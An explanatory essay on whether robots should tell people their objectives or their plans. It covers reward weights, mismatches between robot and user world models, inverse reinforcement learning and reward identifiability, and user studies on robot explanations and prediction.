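# Communicating a robot's objective instead of its plan, and what happens when robot and user model the world differently

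## What a robot plans with, and what it can tell people

A robot that works near people can tell them what it is about to do. It can also communicate its objective, which covers what it is trying to achieve and how much of one benefit it will give up for another. People who understand the objective may then be able to predict the robot's behaviour, even in situations that nobody described to them.

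*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) starts with the example of a self-driving car that must change lanes quickly to make a right turn, but another car is in the way. The self-driving car brakes suddenly and merges behind it, because speeding up to merge in front would be less safe. This may frighten a passenger who doesn't know the car, but one who knows that it puts safety far above speed will expect the braking without being told.

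Huang and colleagues want passengers to be able to anticipate what the car will do, both for their comfort and because people coordinate better with a machine whose movements they can foresee. They think a qualitative sense of the car's trade-offs is enough, without a formula for its objective. But the second passenger's prediction also depends on correct beliefs about other things, such as where the other car is and what braking will achieve.

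### Objective, domain model, plan and policy

A toy version of the merge, with invented numbers, is enough to introduce the terms. It is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. A Markov decision process consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier.

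The car starts out "blocked", which means another car occupies the space beside it. It is "clear" when there is room to move over, and "merged" once it has changed lanes, which ends the episode. When blocked, it can cut in front, which takes it straight to "merged", or brake, which loses two seconds. Braking opens a gap with probability 0.8. Otherwise the other driver slows down too, and the car is still blocked. From "clear", it moves over without losing any time. All this makes up the domain model, which is everything the robot plans with except the objective.

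The objective here has two features, meaning measurable aspects of the behaviour: seconds lost and close passes. Suppose each second lost has a weight of −1 and each close pass a weight of −10. Cutting in scores −10. Braking until a gap opens loses 2 ÷ 0.8 = 2.5 seconds on average and scores −2.5, so the car brakes. If the weight on a close pass were −1, cutting in would score −1 and the car would cut in, even though the road and the options were the same.

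A plan is a sequence of actions chosen for one situation, such as "brake, then move over." This plan fails at the second step one time in five, because the other driver has also slowed down. A policy gives an action for every state, so "brake while blocked, move over when clear" also covers that case.

Huang and colleagues write the general form as a weighted sum. With φ₁ to φₖ for the features and θ₁ to θₖ for their weights, the reward for a step is

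R = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θₖφₖ

and the path ξ that the robot takes in an environment E is the one with the highest total:

ξ = arg max θ·φ(ξ), over all paths possible in E.

Here φ(ξ) adds up each feature along the whole path, with an optional discount on what comes later. E contains the lanes, the other car's movements and the starting position, all of which belong to the domain model. A sum looks like a restrictive choice, but Huang and colleagues point out that it excludes nothing, since a feature can be as complicated as one likes. (A complicated feature is of course harder to explain to a passenger.)

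Raw weights can be misleading when features are on different scales. The simulated car in Huang and colleagues' experiments had five features: closeness to the other car, acceleration, deviation from its initial speed, turning, and distance from its goal. Their weights were −64, −0.1, −1, −0.1 and −0.5. The researchers rescaled the last four features to run from 0 to 1 but left closeness on its own scale, so readers can infer little about the car's priorities from the size of that weight alone. They describe this car as not overly cautious about keeping its distance, unlike the defensive car in their opening example, even though −64 looks like extreme caution.

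Many planning systems start from a goal instead. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) defines a goal as a set of facts that must hold at the end, and assigns every action a cost. An optimal plan reaches the goal at the lowest possible total cost. The costs determine the trade-offs, as the weights do above. Both passengers in the merging car may know that it is heading for the right-hand lane, but they differ in what they know about the trade-off.

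### What a robot can communicate

The merging car could tell its passenger its next action (braking) or its whole plan (braking, letting the other car go by and moving over behind it). It could state its goal of reaching the right-hand lane in time for the turn, or its trade-offs, such as losing several seconds to avoid a close pass. It could also share facts from its domain model, such as the presence of a car that the passenger has not noticed.

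Commercial systems already do some of this. Waymo (2019), the robotaxi company, described a passenger screen that displays "yielding to pedestrians" when the car has stopped for longer than usual, next to a simplified view of what the sensors detect. The screen shows the car's current action, the reason for it and a small part of the domain model. Google Design's *Trusting Driverless Cars* describes a screen that draws the car's trajectory as a green path, which shows its plan, or at least the next part of it.

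Robots less often tell people about their trade-offs. The nearest example is in the manual for Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a system that steers and brakes while an attentive driver stands ready to take over. It offers five speed profiles, from "Sloth", which stays under the speed limit, to "Mad Max", which drives fastest and changes lanes often. The driver can learn something from a profile about how the car balances speed against other things. But the driver chooses the profile, the manual gives no weights for it, and the car's speed also depends on surrounding traffic, posted limits and data from other vehicles. The manual also warns drivers never to predict when the car will stop or continue at an intersection.

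Waymo (2026) has put a test version of a voice assistant, Google's Gemini, in its cars. The assistant can pass on a request to pull over, but it has no access to real-time driving data, so it lacks the information to tell a passenger why the car braked.

Sreedharan and colleagues break a domain model into single statements, such as that a fact holds at the start, that an action requires a certain condition, or that an action has a certain effect. A robot can then send only the statements that matter for the case at hand. This is the idea behind model reconciliation, which explains a plan by telling the user the facts that make it look right. Weights are harder to put into sentences, and Huang and colleagues had their car convey them through selected examples of its driving.

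### Why predicting an agent takes both its aims and its beliefs

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguished several strategies for predicting what a thing will do. With the physical stance, people predict from its material make-up and the laws of physics. With the design stance, they ignore the material and assume that the thing will do what its makers built it to do, which is how they know when an alarm clock will ring without looking inside. When they can't use the design either, they take the intentional stance. They treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to desire, and predict that it will act to further its goals based on its beliefs.

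Dennett's examples include machines. A chess computer will not take a knight, because it "knows" that the capture would lead to the loss of its rook and "wants" to avoid that. A thermostat turns off the boiler once it "believes" that the room has reached the desired temperature. Dennett also argued that anything reliably predictable in this way really is a believer, but the prediction method works whether or not one accepts that.

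Predicting behavior with this method requires knowing both the agent's beliefs and its desires. A thermostat mounted above a radiator shuts off the boiler while the room is still cold, and someone who knows only the temperature setting won't predict this. For a robot that plans, the objective plays the role of desires and the domain model plays the role of beliefs. Dennett's default rule is to assume that an agent believes every relevant truth its experience has made available. That rule is risky for a robot, because its sensors may miss what a person in the same spot would see, or detect something that isn't there.

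Sreedharan and colleagues separate the model the robot plans with from the model the human ascribes to the robot, and they include goals and costs in both. Here the objective is left out of both models, so that we can ask what happens when a user has the objective right and the rest wrong. Let Mᴿ be the robot's domain model and Mᵁ the user's model, which is what the user believes Mᴿ to be. The robot picks the path with the highest θ·φ(ξ) among those possible in Mᴿ. A user who is told θ and reasons perfectly picks the path with the highest value among those possible in Mᵁ. Any difference between Mᴿ and Mᵁ is a model mismatch.

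In the toy merge, a user might know both weights exactly but think the car expects other drivers to leave a gap only one time in ten. Braking would then lose 20 seconds on average and score −20, while cutting in would score −10. The user therefore predicts that this cautious car will cut in, but it brakes.

Mᵁ is a belief about the robot, so it can be wrong even when the user sees the world correctly. If the car's sensors mistake a drifting plastic bag for an obstacle, a passenger who recognises the bag will not expect the car to swerve. Sreedharan and colleagues give an example where the user's model is wrong about the robot's body. Their robot avoids the direct route across a grid because its protruding arm might hit a wall, and an observer whose model leaves out the arm sees a pointless detour. They call behaviour "explicable" when it is close to what the user expects given the user's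 model. To behave explicably, the robot must estimate Mᵁ, which it cannot observe.

### Predictable and legible motion

The passenger in the merging car reasons from the objective to the action. A bystander often has to reason the other way, from a movement to its purpose. Anca Dragan's research on robot arms gave each direction its own name. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, define predictable motion as motion that matches what an observer would expect, given the goal. Legible motion lets an observer infer the correct goal quickly and confidently. (Sreedharan and colleagues use "predictable" differently, for behaviour whose opening steps leave few ways to continue. Their "explicable" is closer to Dragan's term.)

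When a robot hand reaches for one of two objects that stand close together, predictable and legible paths differ. The predictable path goes straight to the target, but it is not very legible because for much of the way the hand could equally be heading for the neighbouring object. A legible path bends away from the other object and reveals the target early, but someone who already knew the target would not expect the bend. Dragan and Srinivasa compare this to handwriting. People write clearly, with some effort, when others must read the page, but a friend who opened their diary would expect their usual scrawl.

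Both properties have a mathematical form. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that the observer expects efficient movement, measured by a cost C such as the length of the path. The most predictable path is then the cheapest one to the known goal, and other paths become exponentially less likely as their cost rises: P(ξ) ∝ exp(−C[ξ]). Legibility runs the same model backwards through Bayes' rule:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | goal) × P(goal).

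If the movement so far is a direct route to one object but a detour on the way to the other, the first object becomes the more likely goal. The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal over the whole path, giving more weight to the early part. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same logic to infer trade-offs as well as goals, by looking for an objective that the observed behaviour serves well.

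Dragan and Srinivasa tested the distinction on 432 people recruited online, who watched videos of a simulated point, a two-armed robot called HERB, and a human. Some participants imagined the path they expected towards a known goal, then rated how well the video matched it. Paths intended to be predictable scored 0.8 points higher than legible ones on a seven-point scale. Other participants stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal. Legible paths scored 6.75 on a measure that rewarded early correct answers, compared with 5.73 for predictable ones. Both effects were statistically significant but small.

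The most interesting result is for HERB, whose straight, "predictable" reach matched people's expectations no better than the bent one. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five further novices what they expected HERB to do. All five knew the goal, but each expected a different movement. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object on a direct approach. Another expected it to be more careful than a human. A third thought it was too inflexible for a natural reach and would move one joint at a time. A fourth expected it to grasp the bottle from above, because that would suit its hand better, and the fifth expected it to push against the other object as a prop. Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that each novice expected a different cost function, but at least three of the reasons concern what HERB's body can do, which belongs to the domain model.

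## What an objective predicts that a single plan does not

The five novices had different ideas about HERB's body, but an objective is most useful for prediction when the robot and the user agree about everything else. Suppose they have the same domain model and the user is willing to do some arithmetic.

The claim that an objective carries over to new situations comes from research on machines that learn from people. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) looked for ways to extract a reward function from observed behaviour. They considered the reward function, rather than the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a phrase quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) called this idea a presupposition of all reinforcement learning,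 the branch of AI in which programs learn to collect as much reward as possible. Later researchers have had to find out when this assumption holds.

Abbeel and Ng give the example of highway driving. A car can't simply repeat the path an expert driver took, because the traffic is different each time. The expert's trade-offs between factors such as speed, following distance and lane changes stay the same. These trade-offs, together with the probabilities of each action's outcomes, determine the best way to drive in any traffic.

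### Two corridors in a hospital

A hospital robot carries medicines from the pharmacy to a ward. Corridor A takes 40 seconds, but there may be people in it. Corridor B takes 60 seconds and is empty. The robot's cost is the number of seconds plus w for each person it passes, with w = 5, so it will spend up to five extra seconds for each person it avoids. (All these numbers are invented.) If there are n people in corridor A, the costs are

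cost of A = 40 + 5n

cost of B = 60

The robot takes the corridor with the lower cost. That is corridor A if fewer than four people are in it, and corridor B if more than four people are in A. With exactly four people in A, both corridors have a cost of 60.

If the robot announces "I will take A", the nurses on the ward know how it will make this trip. They can't tell from this what it will do in the afternoon, when the visitors arrive. If they know the objective, they can work out the afternoon as well, along with situations that nobody had in mind when they learned about it:

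| Situation | Cost of A | Cost of B | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people in A | 50 | 60 | A |
| Six people in A | 70 | 60 | B |
| Six people in A, three in B | 70 | 75 | A |
| Six people in A, and building work slows B to 80 seconds | 70 | 80 | A |
| Four people in A, and a new corridor C takes 50 seconds with one person in it | 60 | 60 | C, which costs 55 |

A policy also covers more than one trip. The rule "take A if there are fewer than four people in it, otherwise take B" is about as short as the objective, and it gives the right answer in the first two rows. But it is wrong in the next two, and it doesn't mention corridor C. The number four comes from dividing B's 20 extra seconds by w, so it depends on the building, while w does not. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.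 A policy copied from an expert is tied to the environment where it was copied, whereas a reward can in principle transfer to others. In their experiments, the reward their method inferred generalised to unseen environments better than the imitation methods they tested.

The rule is only short because one number decides everything. With ten corridors and anywhere from zero to nine people in each, a table with an entry for every situation would have ten billion entries. The objective would still be seconds plus five per person. (A clever programmer could of course compress the table, and the obvious way to do so is to write down the objective.)

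### How little one trip reveals

Now suppose the nurses don't know the value of w. They know that the robot weighs seconds against people and takes the corridor with the better total, and they try to learn w by watching it.

One morning the robot takes A with two people there, so 40 + 2w ≤ 60 and w is at most 10. A robot that gave people no weight (w = 0) would have made the same choice. Later the robot takes B when there are five people in A, so 60 ≤ 40 + 5w and w is at least 4. The nurses now know that w lies between 4 and 10. They can predict A for one or two people and B for five or more. They can't predict the choice for three people, which depends on whether w is above or below 6⅔, or for four, which depends on whether w is above or below 5.

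In general, if the robot takes A past n people, w is at most 20/n, and if it avoids them, w is at least 20/n. Taking A when it is empty gives no information about w. Huang and colleagues make the same point about cars. On a highway with no other traffic, a car drives at the speed limit and stays in its lane, however it trades efficiency against distance from other cars. A passenger could watch it for hours and still be surprised by the first difficult merge. An announced plan has the same weakness because it gives the listener only one choice to reason from.

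*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) describes a delivery robot that takes two extra steps to go around a patch of mud. An observer can infer that the robot's penalty for mud is at least as large as its penalty for two steps, but it could be a hundred times larger. To set an upper limit, the robot can then drive straight through mud when avoiding it would take four extra steps. The actual penalty for mud is three times the penalty for a step, and the observer needs both demonstrations to get near that figure.

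### Half-spaces and behavioural equivalence

The inequalities for w are a simple case of a result by Ng and Russell that applies to any number of weights. To see the connection, describe each corridor by its two features, seconds and people. With two people in corridor A, A is (40, 2) and B is (60, 0). Let θ₁ be the reward weight on seconds and θ₂ the weight on people, both of them negative or zero because these are costs. If the robot takes A, then

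40θ₁ + 2θ₂ ≥ 60θ₁ + 0θ₂, or −20θ₁ + 2θ₂ ≥ 0.

If we plot θ₁ against θ₂, the weights that satisfy this inequality lie on one side of a straight line through the origin. With three weights, the line becomes a plane, and the region on one side of it is called a half-space. Substituting θ₁ = −1 and θ₂ = −w gives w ≤ 10 again.

A robot usually makes many choices in a row, so the comparison has to include what happens after each one. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, summarise Ng and Russell's general condition as follows, here with θ for the weights:

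θ · (μ(s,a) − μ(s,b)) ≥ 0

Here a is an action that the policy takes in state s, and b is any other action available there. The term μ(s,a) is the expected discounted feature totals if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Each pair of actions gives one half-space of weights. The intersection of these half-spaces is the policy's behavioural equivalence class, the set of reward functions that make the policy optimal.

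A single demonstration gives half-spaces only for the states the robot passes through, so it usually leaves more objectives possible than the whole policy does. Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a grid of six cells, some white and one grey, and an exit in the top left corner. One demonstration shows that neither colour has a positive reward and that grey is no better than white, but the two might be equally good. A demonstration from the top right corner, where the best route goes around the grey cell, narrows the possibilities as far as the whole policy would.

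In larger worlds, conveying an objective takes more than one well-chosen example. Brown and Niekum generated 20 random grids of 81 cells with eight features, and had a program infer the reward from single steps of the optimal policy. Their algorithm chose about 17 steps per grid to cover all the half-spaces, and the program then picked a wrong action in fewer than 1% of states. With an older selection method, which stopped after about five steps, it did so in 31% of states.

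Even complete knowledge of the policy does not fully determine the weights. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the robot's behaviour unchanged, so a robot with weights of −2 and −10 behaves exactly like one with −1 and −5. Lee and colleagues therefore fix the length of the weight vector, which leaves a sphere of possible weights, and measure the information in a demonstration by how much of that sphere it rules out. Fixing the length also excludes the all-zero objective, which is consistent with any behaviour.

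### Equivalent objectives can come apart

Suppose the hospital buys a second robot, with w = 6. It takes corridor A when three people are there, at a cost of 58, and corridor B when there are four. If the first robot, with w = 5, chooses B whenever the costs are equal, the two robots always make the same choices in these corridors. Any other robot with w between 5 and 6⅔ would make the same choices too. Then a renovation lengthens the trip through corridor B to 90 seconds. With nine people in corridor A, the first robot still takes A, at a cost of 85, but the second takes B because A would cost it 94. A nurse could not have predicted this difference from the robots' earlier choices, even after watching both for years.

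Ng and Russell praised rewards as transferable, but in the same paper they identified the main obstacle to inferring one that transfers, which is that many reward functions can fit one policy. They call this "degeneracy" and name it as a key issue. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study the obstacle systematically in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They call a reward "partially identifiable" when even infinite data would leave several candidates. This ambiguity does no harm if all the candidates lead to the same result in the intended use. Before the renovation, any w between 5 and 6⅔ would have served the nurses equally well (except for ties). Abbeel and Ng's method likewise finds a policy that performs about as well as the expert's in the same environment, without necessarily recovering the expert's reward.

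Some differences between reward functions are harmless in every environment. Imagine that the robot gets 30 points for entering corridor A and loses 30 points on leaving it. The bonus always cancels out, so it has no effect on the choice of corridor. This is an example of potential shaping, which changes a reward R to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the state that the robot reaches, γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state (zero for a state that ends the episode). Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that such a change preserves the optimal policies. They also proved that any other added reward can change the best policy, unless one assumes more about the environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result to cases where certain facts about the environment are known.

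Potential shaping doesn't change the robot's behaviour, but it can change what people conclude from its objective. A nurse who reads in the manual that the robot gets 30 points for entering corridor A, and misses the deduction at the other end, will think that the robot prefers corridor A. The bonus and the deduction can also fail to cancel if an engineer averages the shaping term over the outcomes in one building and stores the result as a fixed reward for each action, because the averages will be wrong in a building where the same actions have different outcomes.

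Other differences are harmless until the environment changes. Suppose corridor A is empty but has a faulty door that sticks half the time. The trip takes 40 seconds if the door opens and 100 seconds if it sticks. One robot's penalty for a corridor is the average travel time in seconds, so its penalty for A is 70. Another robot has a fixed penalty of 70 for A, whatever the door does. Both have a penalty of 60 for corridor B, so they take B. Once someone repairs the door, the first robot's penalty for A falls to 40 and it switches to A, while the second robot stays with B.

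Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem can be arbitrarily bad. For any true reward and any two environments, there is another reward that fits the same behaviour in the first environment, but whose average value in the second can be anything at all for every action whose outcome probabilities differ between the two. The proof needs rewards that can depend on the state the robot ends up in, and simpler reward functions don't have this particular ambiguity. Users who know the features also face less ambiguity. Nurses who know that the robot counts only seconds and people can rule out a fixed penalty for corridor A, but they still can't tell w = 5 from w = 6.

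In the worst case, the inferred objective is the opposite of the true one. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, in which an expert gets a reward for being in state 1. In the first environment, the expert's actions don't affect which state comes next, so its behaviour fits the opposite reward equally well. In a second environment, one action has a very small effect on the next state, and the opposite reward still fits almost perfectly. In a third, where an agent in state 1 can choose to stay or leave, an agent with the opposite reward leaves.

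Earlier theory had suggested that experts in two suitably different environments were enough to identify a reward, up to a constant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's two environments formally meet this condition, but their example shows that with a limited number of demonstrations, it also matters how much the environments differ. They prove that transfer works when the environments differ enough. Villin and colleagues let the learner choose where to watch the expert next, which took up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. Their learner is an algorithm that already knows the features, but the same strategy makes sense for the nurses. Seeing the first robot take A past nine people after the renovation shows that w is at most 50/9, or about 5.6, which rules out the second robot's value of 6.

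All these ambiguities arise because somebody has to infer the objective from behaviour. If the manufacturer tells the nurses that w is 5, they can predict what the robot will do in both the old building and the new one. This is a good reason to state objectives where possible, though doing so only helps if the manufacturer knows the robot's real objective.

### Ties and near-ties

Even a nurse who knows the objective exactly can't predict which corridor the robot will take when four people are in corridor A, because both corridors cost 60. The robot must break the tie somehow, such as by choosing at random or taking the first corridor on its list, but the objective doesn't include that rule. Ties are common wherever several routes are equally long. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) asked people to predict an agent's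 moves on a grid, and left out states with several optimal actions to avoid ambiguity. That is sensible for an experiment, but test scores of this kind don't count cases where the objective doesn't determine the action.

Predictions can also fail when two routes have nearly equal costs. A nurse who remembers w as 4.5 will put the cost of A with four people at 58 and confidently predict A. The same error would do no harm with one person or ten people in the corridor. When the costs are so close, the robot loses little or nothing by taking either route, but a wrong prediction may matter to a nurse who has just parked a trolley in corridor B.

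Ties are very informative for someone who doesn't know the objective. If the robot takes A past four people on one day and avoids four people on the next, the first choice implies that w is at most 5 and the second that it is at least 5. The nurses can then conclude that w is exactly 5, as long as they are right that the robot always takes an optimal route.

### When a plan is more useful

For a single trip that is about to start, few messages are more useful than "I will take A". It settles ties between routes and requires no arithmetic, and people on the ward can use it even if they can't see how many people are in corridor A.

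Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, worked out when this advantage runs out, although they studied messages from people to machines. Their speaker is a guide who helps a listener pick mushrooms. An instruction names one mushroom to pick, and a description gives the value of one feature, for example that blue mushrooms are worth −2. The guide sees the first patch of mushrooms but not the later ones. If the listener will visit H patches in all, the average value of a message is

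(1/H) × (value in the present patch) + (1 − 1/H) × (average value in future patches).

With H = 1, only the present patch counts, and an instruction to pick the best mushroom there earns the highest possible reward. But each patch holds three of nine possible mushrooms, so each mushroom appears in only a third of patches, and in the others the listener has to pick at random. A description is useful in many more patches. In the simulations, instructions were better for short visits and descriptions for longer ones. Descriptions came close to instructions even for a single patch, because one feature is often enough to single out the best of three mushrooms. Sumers and colleagues note that the advantage of instructions grows with the number of options.

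People seem to understand this without any mathematics. Sumers and colleagues asked 99 participants to advise 28 tourists each, who would each visit one, two or four patches. Nearly all the participants used both instructions and descriptions. They favoured instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for the rest.

The same trade-off applies to the hospital robot. Suppose one nurse has heard a single announcement, so she predicts that trip correctly and guesses the later ones by tossing a coin. Another nurse knows the objective but makes an arithmetic mistake on one trip in five. Over two trips, the first nurse is right 75% of the time on average and the second 80%. If the second nurse makes a mistake on two trips in five, the first has the higher average until the fifth trip, when both average 60%. The value of an objective therefore depends heavily on how well people can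 use it, which has to be measured in experiments.

The comparison also assumes that the robot makes only one announcement. If it announced its plan before every trip, nobody would need the objective to predict that trip. The objective would still be useful to people who have to make decisions before the plan is announced, such as a nurse planning where to put beds tomorrow, or a manager who wants to know whether a new corridor would keep the robot away from visitors. People can also combine the two messages. A nurse who knows that w is 5 and hears "I will take A" can conclude, without looking, that there are at most four people in the corridor.

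## Experiments on announcing actions and explaining aims

Different experiments on what robots tell people have measured at least three outcomes: whether people predict the robot correctly, whether they go along with it, and how much they trust it. One outcome does not guarantee another. A nurse may know which corridor a hospital robot will take and still refuse to move a trolley out of its way, or may trust the robot completely and be wrong about where it is going.

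### Which part of a plan to mention first

Robots that describe their plans usually start with the first step. Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, argue that this wastes the listener's time, because many different plans begin in the same way. Their robot has a model of its own plan, goal and beliefs, and a second model that estimates what the user thinks these are. It measures the gap between the two with a quantity called cross-entropy. For a robot with one plan π, and one set of goals and beliefs b, this is

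H = −log Pᵁ(b) − log Pᵁ(π | b)

where Pᵁ is the probability that the user assigns, according to the robot's estimate. H is zero if the user is certain of the right goal, beliefs and plan, and it grows as these seem less likely to the user. The information gain of a message is the amount by which it lowers H.

Suppose a user thinks a robot could leave a warehouse by any of three doors, with one equally likely plan for each door. With logarithms to base 2, H is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If all three plans go through the central corridor, "I will go to the central corridor" has no information gain. "I will leave by the bottom door" lowers H to zero. A message that fits two of the three plans, including the right one, lowers H to 1 bit. If the robot mentions an action that isn't in its plan, the user gives the true plan a probability of zero and the loss is infinite.

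The best actions to mention are therefore those that belong to the robot's plan and to few of the alternatives. To choose three actions from a ten-step plan, the robot calculates the information gain for each of the 120 combinations, picks the one with the most, and announces its actions in plan order.

When Persiani and Hellström ran this method on six standard planning domains, it tended to pick actions close to the goal first. The last steps of a plan usually distinguish one goal from another, and a rational agent has little reason to achieve one goal and then pursue another. Once the goal was clear, the most informative actions were those that revealed the robot's beliefs about its situation. Reading out the plan backwards was about as informative for the first tenth of the actions, but not after that.

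They then asked ten people to imagine meeting a robot in a warehouse corridor. In each of 12 scenarios, the robot had to collect two objects and leave by one of three doors, and in half of them it also had to recharge. The participants saw a map and read one more sentence of the plan at each step. Each time, they picked the robot's goal from three options or said they didn't know. With the informative order, participants named the right goal 85% of the time after reading 20% of the plan, or about two actions. They needed half the plan to reach that level with the reverse order, and almost all of it with the normal order. Participants found the right answer significantly earlier with the informative order than with the normal order (p = 0.0014) or the reverse order (p = 0.04), although ten people is a small sample.

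In one scenario, the informative order began with "I will grab a red circle", "I will grab a blue cube" and "I will exit from the bottom door". These sentences practically state the goal. Persiani and Hellström conclude that the goal is the most informative thing to communicate, because people can work out much of the plan from it. This is encouraging for communicating robots' objectives, but the participants only had to name the goal, not predict the robot's route or what it would do in a different warehouse. They also had a thorough introduction to the domain and saw the same map as the robot, and the method assumes that the user knows how the robot plans.

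A robot can often reach a goal in several ways. *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (2018) presents a method in which the robot chooses its first few actions so that people who know the goal can infer the rest. A robot with errands in three rooms might start at the far end of the corridor, even if that takes slightly longer, because people can then easily tell the order in which it will visit the other two. The paper defines t-predictability as how accurately and confidently observers can predict the remaining plan from the goal and the first t actions. In an online experiment and a study with physical robots, this method led to better collaboration than planning only for efficiency.

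### Confidence and correct predictions

People have a stronger interest in knowing a robot's next movement when it is shaving their arm. *CoRI* (Wang, Küçüktabak and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that describes such movements in advance. It draws the robot's planned path onto a camera image, with colours for speed and force, and a vision-language model interprets the picture. A second language model then writes a sentence for each part of the movement, which the robot starts shortly before that part begins. The sentences cover the purpose of the movement, how the robot's arm will move, and anything the person needs to do, such as taking a bite.

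Sixteen people each completed 18 trials of feeding, simulated bathing with a dry cloth, and simulated shaving with a plastic razor head. In some trials the robot used CoRI, in others it used a fixed script that named only the nearest body part, such as "I'm moving towards your [elbow]," and in others it was silent. With CoRI, most participants rated the statement "I felt confident predicting the robot's next action" near the maximum of 7. These ratings were significantly higher than with the script or silence.

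The participants rated their own confidence, but nobody checked their predictions. In one version of the bathing task, the robot wiped from wrist to elbow with increasing force, and in the other it kept the force constant and then continued faster towards the shoulder. The researchers could easily have checked predictions by pausing the robot at the elbow and asking participants what came next. They note that they did not measure trust, comfort or perceived safety either.

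In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) measured both people's trust in a robot and how well they could predict its actions. The robot opened medicine bottles, some of which had a safety lock. According to the news site Inverse, there were 150 participants, all students. One group watched videos of the robot without any explanation. The other groups also saw either the robot's sequence of steps (the "symbolic" display), the forces on its gripper (the "haptic" display), both of these, or a text summary. All the participants rated their trust in the robot, then watched new videos without explanations and picked the robot's next action from eight options.

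| Explanation | Average trust rating | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48% |
| Text summary | 70.1 | 59% |
| Haptic | 75.7 | 54% |
| Symbolic | 81.9 | 64% |
| Symbolic and haptic | 82.6 | 64% |

The students who read the text summary predicted the robot's behavior better than those who had no explanation, but they trusted it no more. Those who saw the gripper forces trusted the robot somewhat more than the text group did, but predicted its behavior somewhat less well. Individual scores varied a lot, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Measuring only trust would have hidden the benefit of the text. The explanations described the robot's steps or its sensor readings rather than its objective, and everyone could see that it was trying to open the bottle.

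### Going along with a robot that claims to know best

A robot may also need people to change what they are doing. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017), the robot HERB and a person have to carry a table out of a room. They can rotate the table so that HERB faces either the door or the room. Facing the door is better because HERB's forward sensor can then detect the exit. The 151 participants, recruited online, chose rotations by clicking buttons and watched the result on video. The table started at a slight angle that made the worse option look closer, so that people would tend to prefer it. If the person and HERB tried to turn the table in opposite directions, it didn't move.

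The three versions of HERB had different ways to respond to such a disagreement. One could only keep pushing or give in, and 60% of its partners switched to the better direction. Another could also say "I think I know the best way of doing the task", and 79% switched. The third could give a command, such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise", and all of its partners switched. The command version did significantly better than the other two, but the difference between 79% and 60% was not statistically significant. HERB did not always speak, so these figures include people who switched after one disagreement without hearing a message.

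The participants also rated HERB's trustworthiness on a five-point scale. Ratings for the commanding and silent versions were equivalent to within half a point. Nikolaidis and colleagues could not show the same for the version that claimed to know best, and they interpreted this as a loss of trust. The test doesn't support a conclusion that strong, but some comments are consistent with it, such as one participant's remark that "he thinks that he knows better than me." In a follow-up study with 52 people, HERB said "I know the best way" without "I think", and 90% switched. This was not significantly more than 79%, and some participants still thought the robot was wrong.

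This experiment doesn't show that people respond better to instructions than to objectives, because "I think I know the best way" is hardly an objective. "Best" could mean a faster trip, a lower risk of hitting the door frame or less strain on the person's back. Even someone who believed the robot couldn't work out from this statement which way to turn the table, whereas the command specified the direction. The participants also had no way to check the claim, and Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that some may have found it offensive.

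For a fairer test, HERB could say that its goal is to get the table out without a collision, and that it can't see the door when it faces the room. The first statement describes part of its objective and the second describes part of its domain model. A person would need both to conclude that HERB should face the door. Nikolaidis and colleagues propose trying the second statement in future work, and note that it is hard to turn a cost function into a spoken explanation. Even then, the experiment would measure cooperation rather than understanding, and people can understand a robot's objective exactly and still prefer their own way.

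### Reasons that people can check

In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) put 64 students in a driving simulator with a car that braked by itself when debris or a jaywalker appeared. About a second before it braked, each driver heard a "how" message ("Car is braking"), a "why" message ("Obstacle ahead"), a combination of the two, or nothing.

Drivers who heard a reason, with or without the announcement, had a better opinion of the car's automation. They felt best when they heard only the reason, "Obstacle ahead", and worst when they heard both messages, which the researchers attribute to having too much to take in at once. But drivers who heard both drove most safely, going over the edge of the road 1.06 times on average, compared with 2.81 times for those who heard only the announcement, "Car is braking". Among drivers who did not hear the announcement, the reason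 made no difference to how often they went over the edge. The other five safety measures, including collisions, showed no significant effects. The results are better evidence against announcing an action without a reason than for giving the reason alone.

"Obstacle ahead" is a fact about the road, so it belongs to the car's domain model. The drivers could supply the objective because people assume a car tries not to hit things. Once they knew about the obstacle, the braking made sense. Koo and colleagues didn't ask anyone to predict what the car would do.

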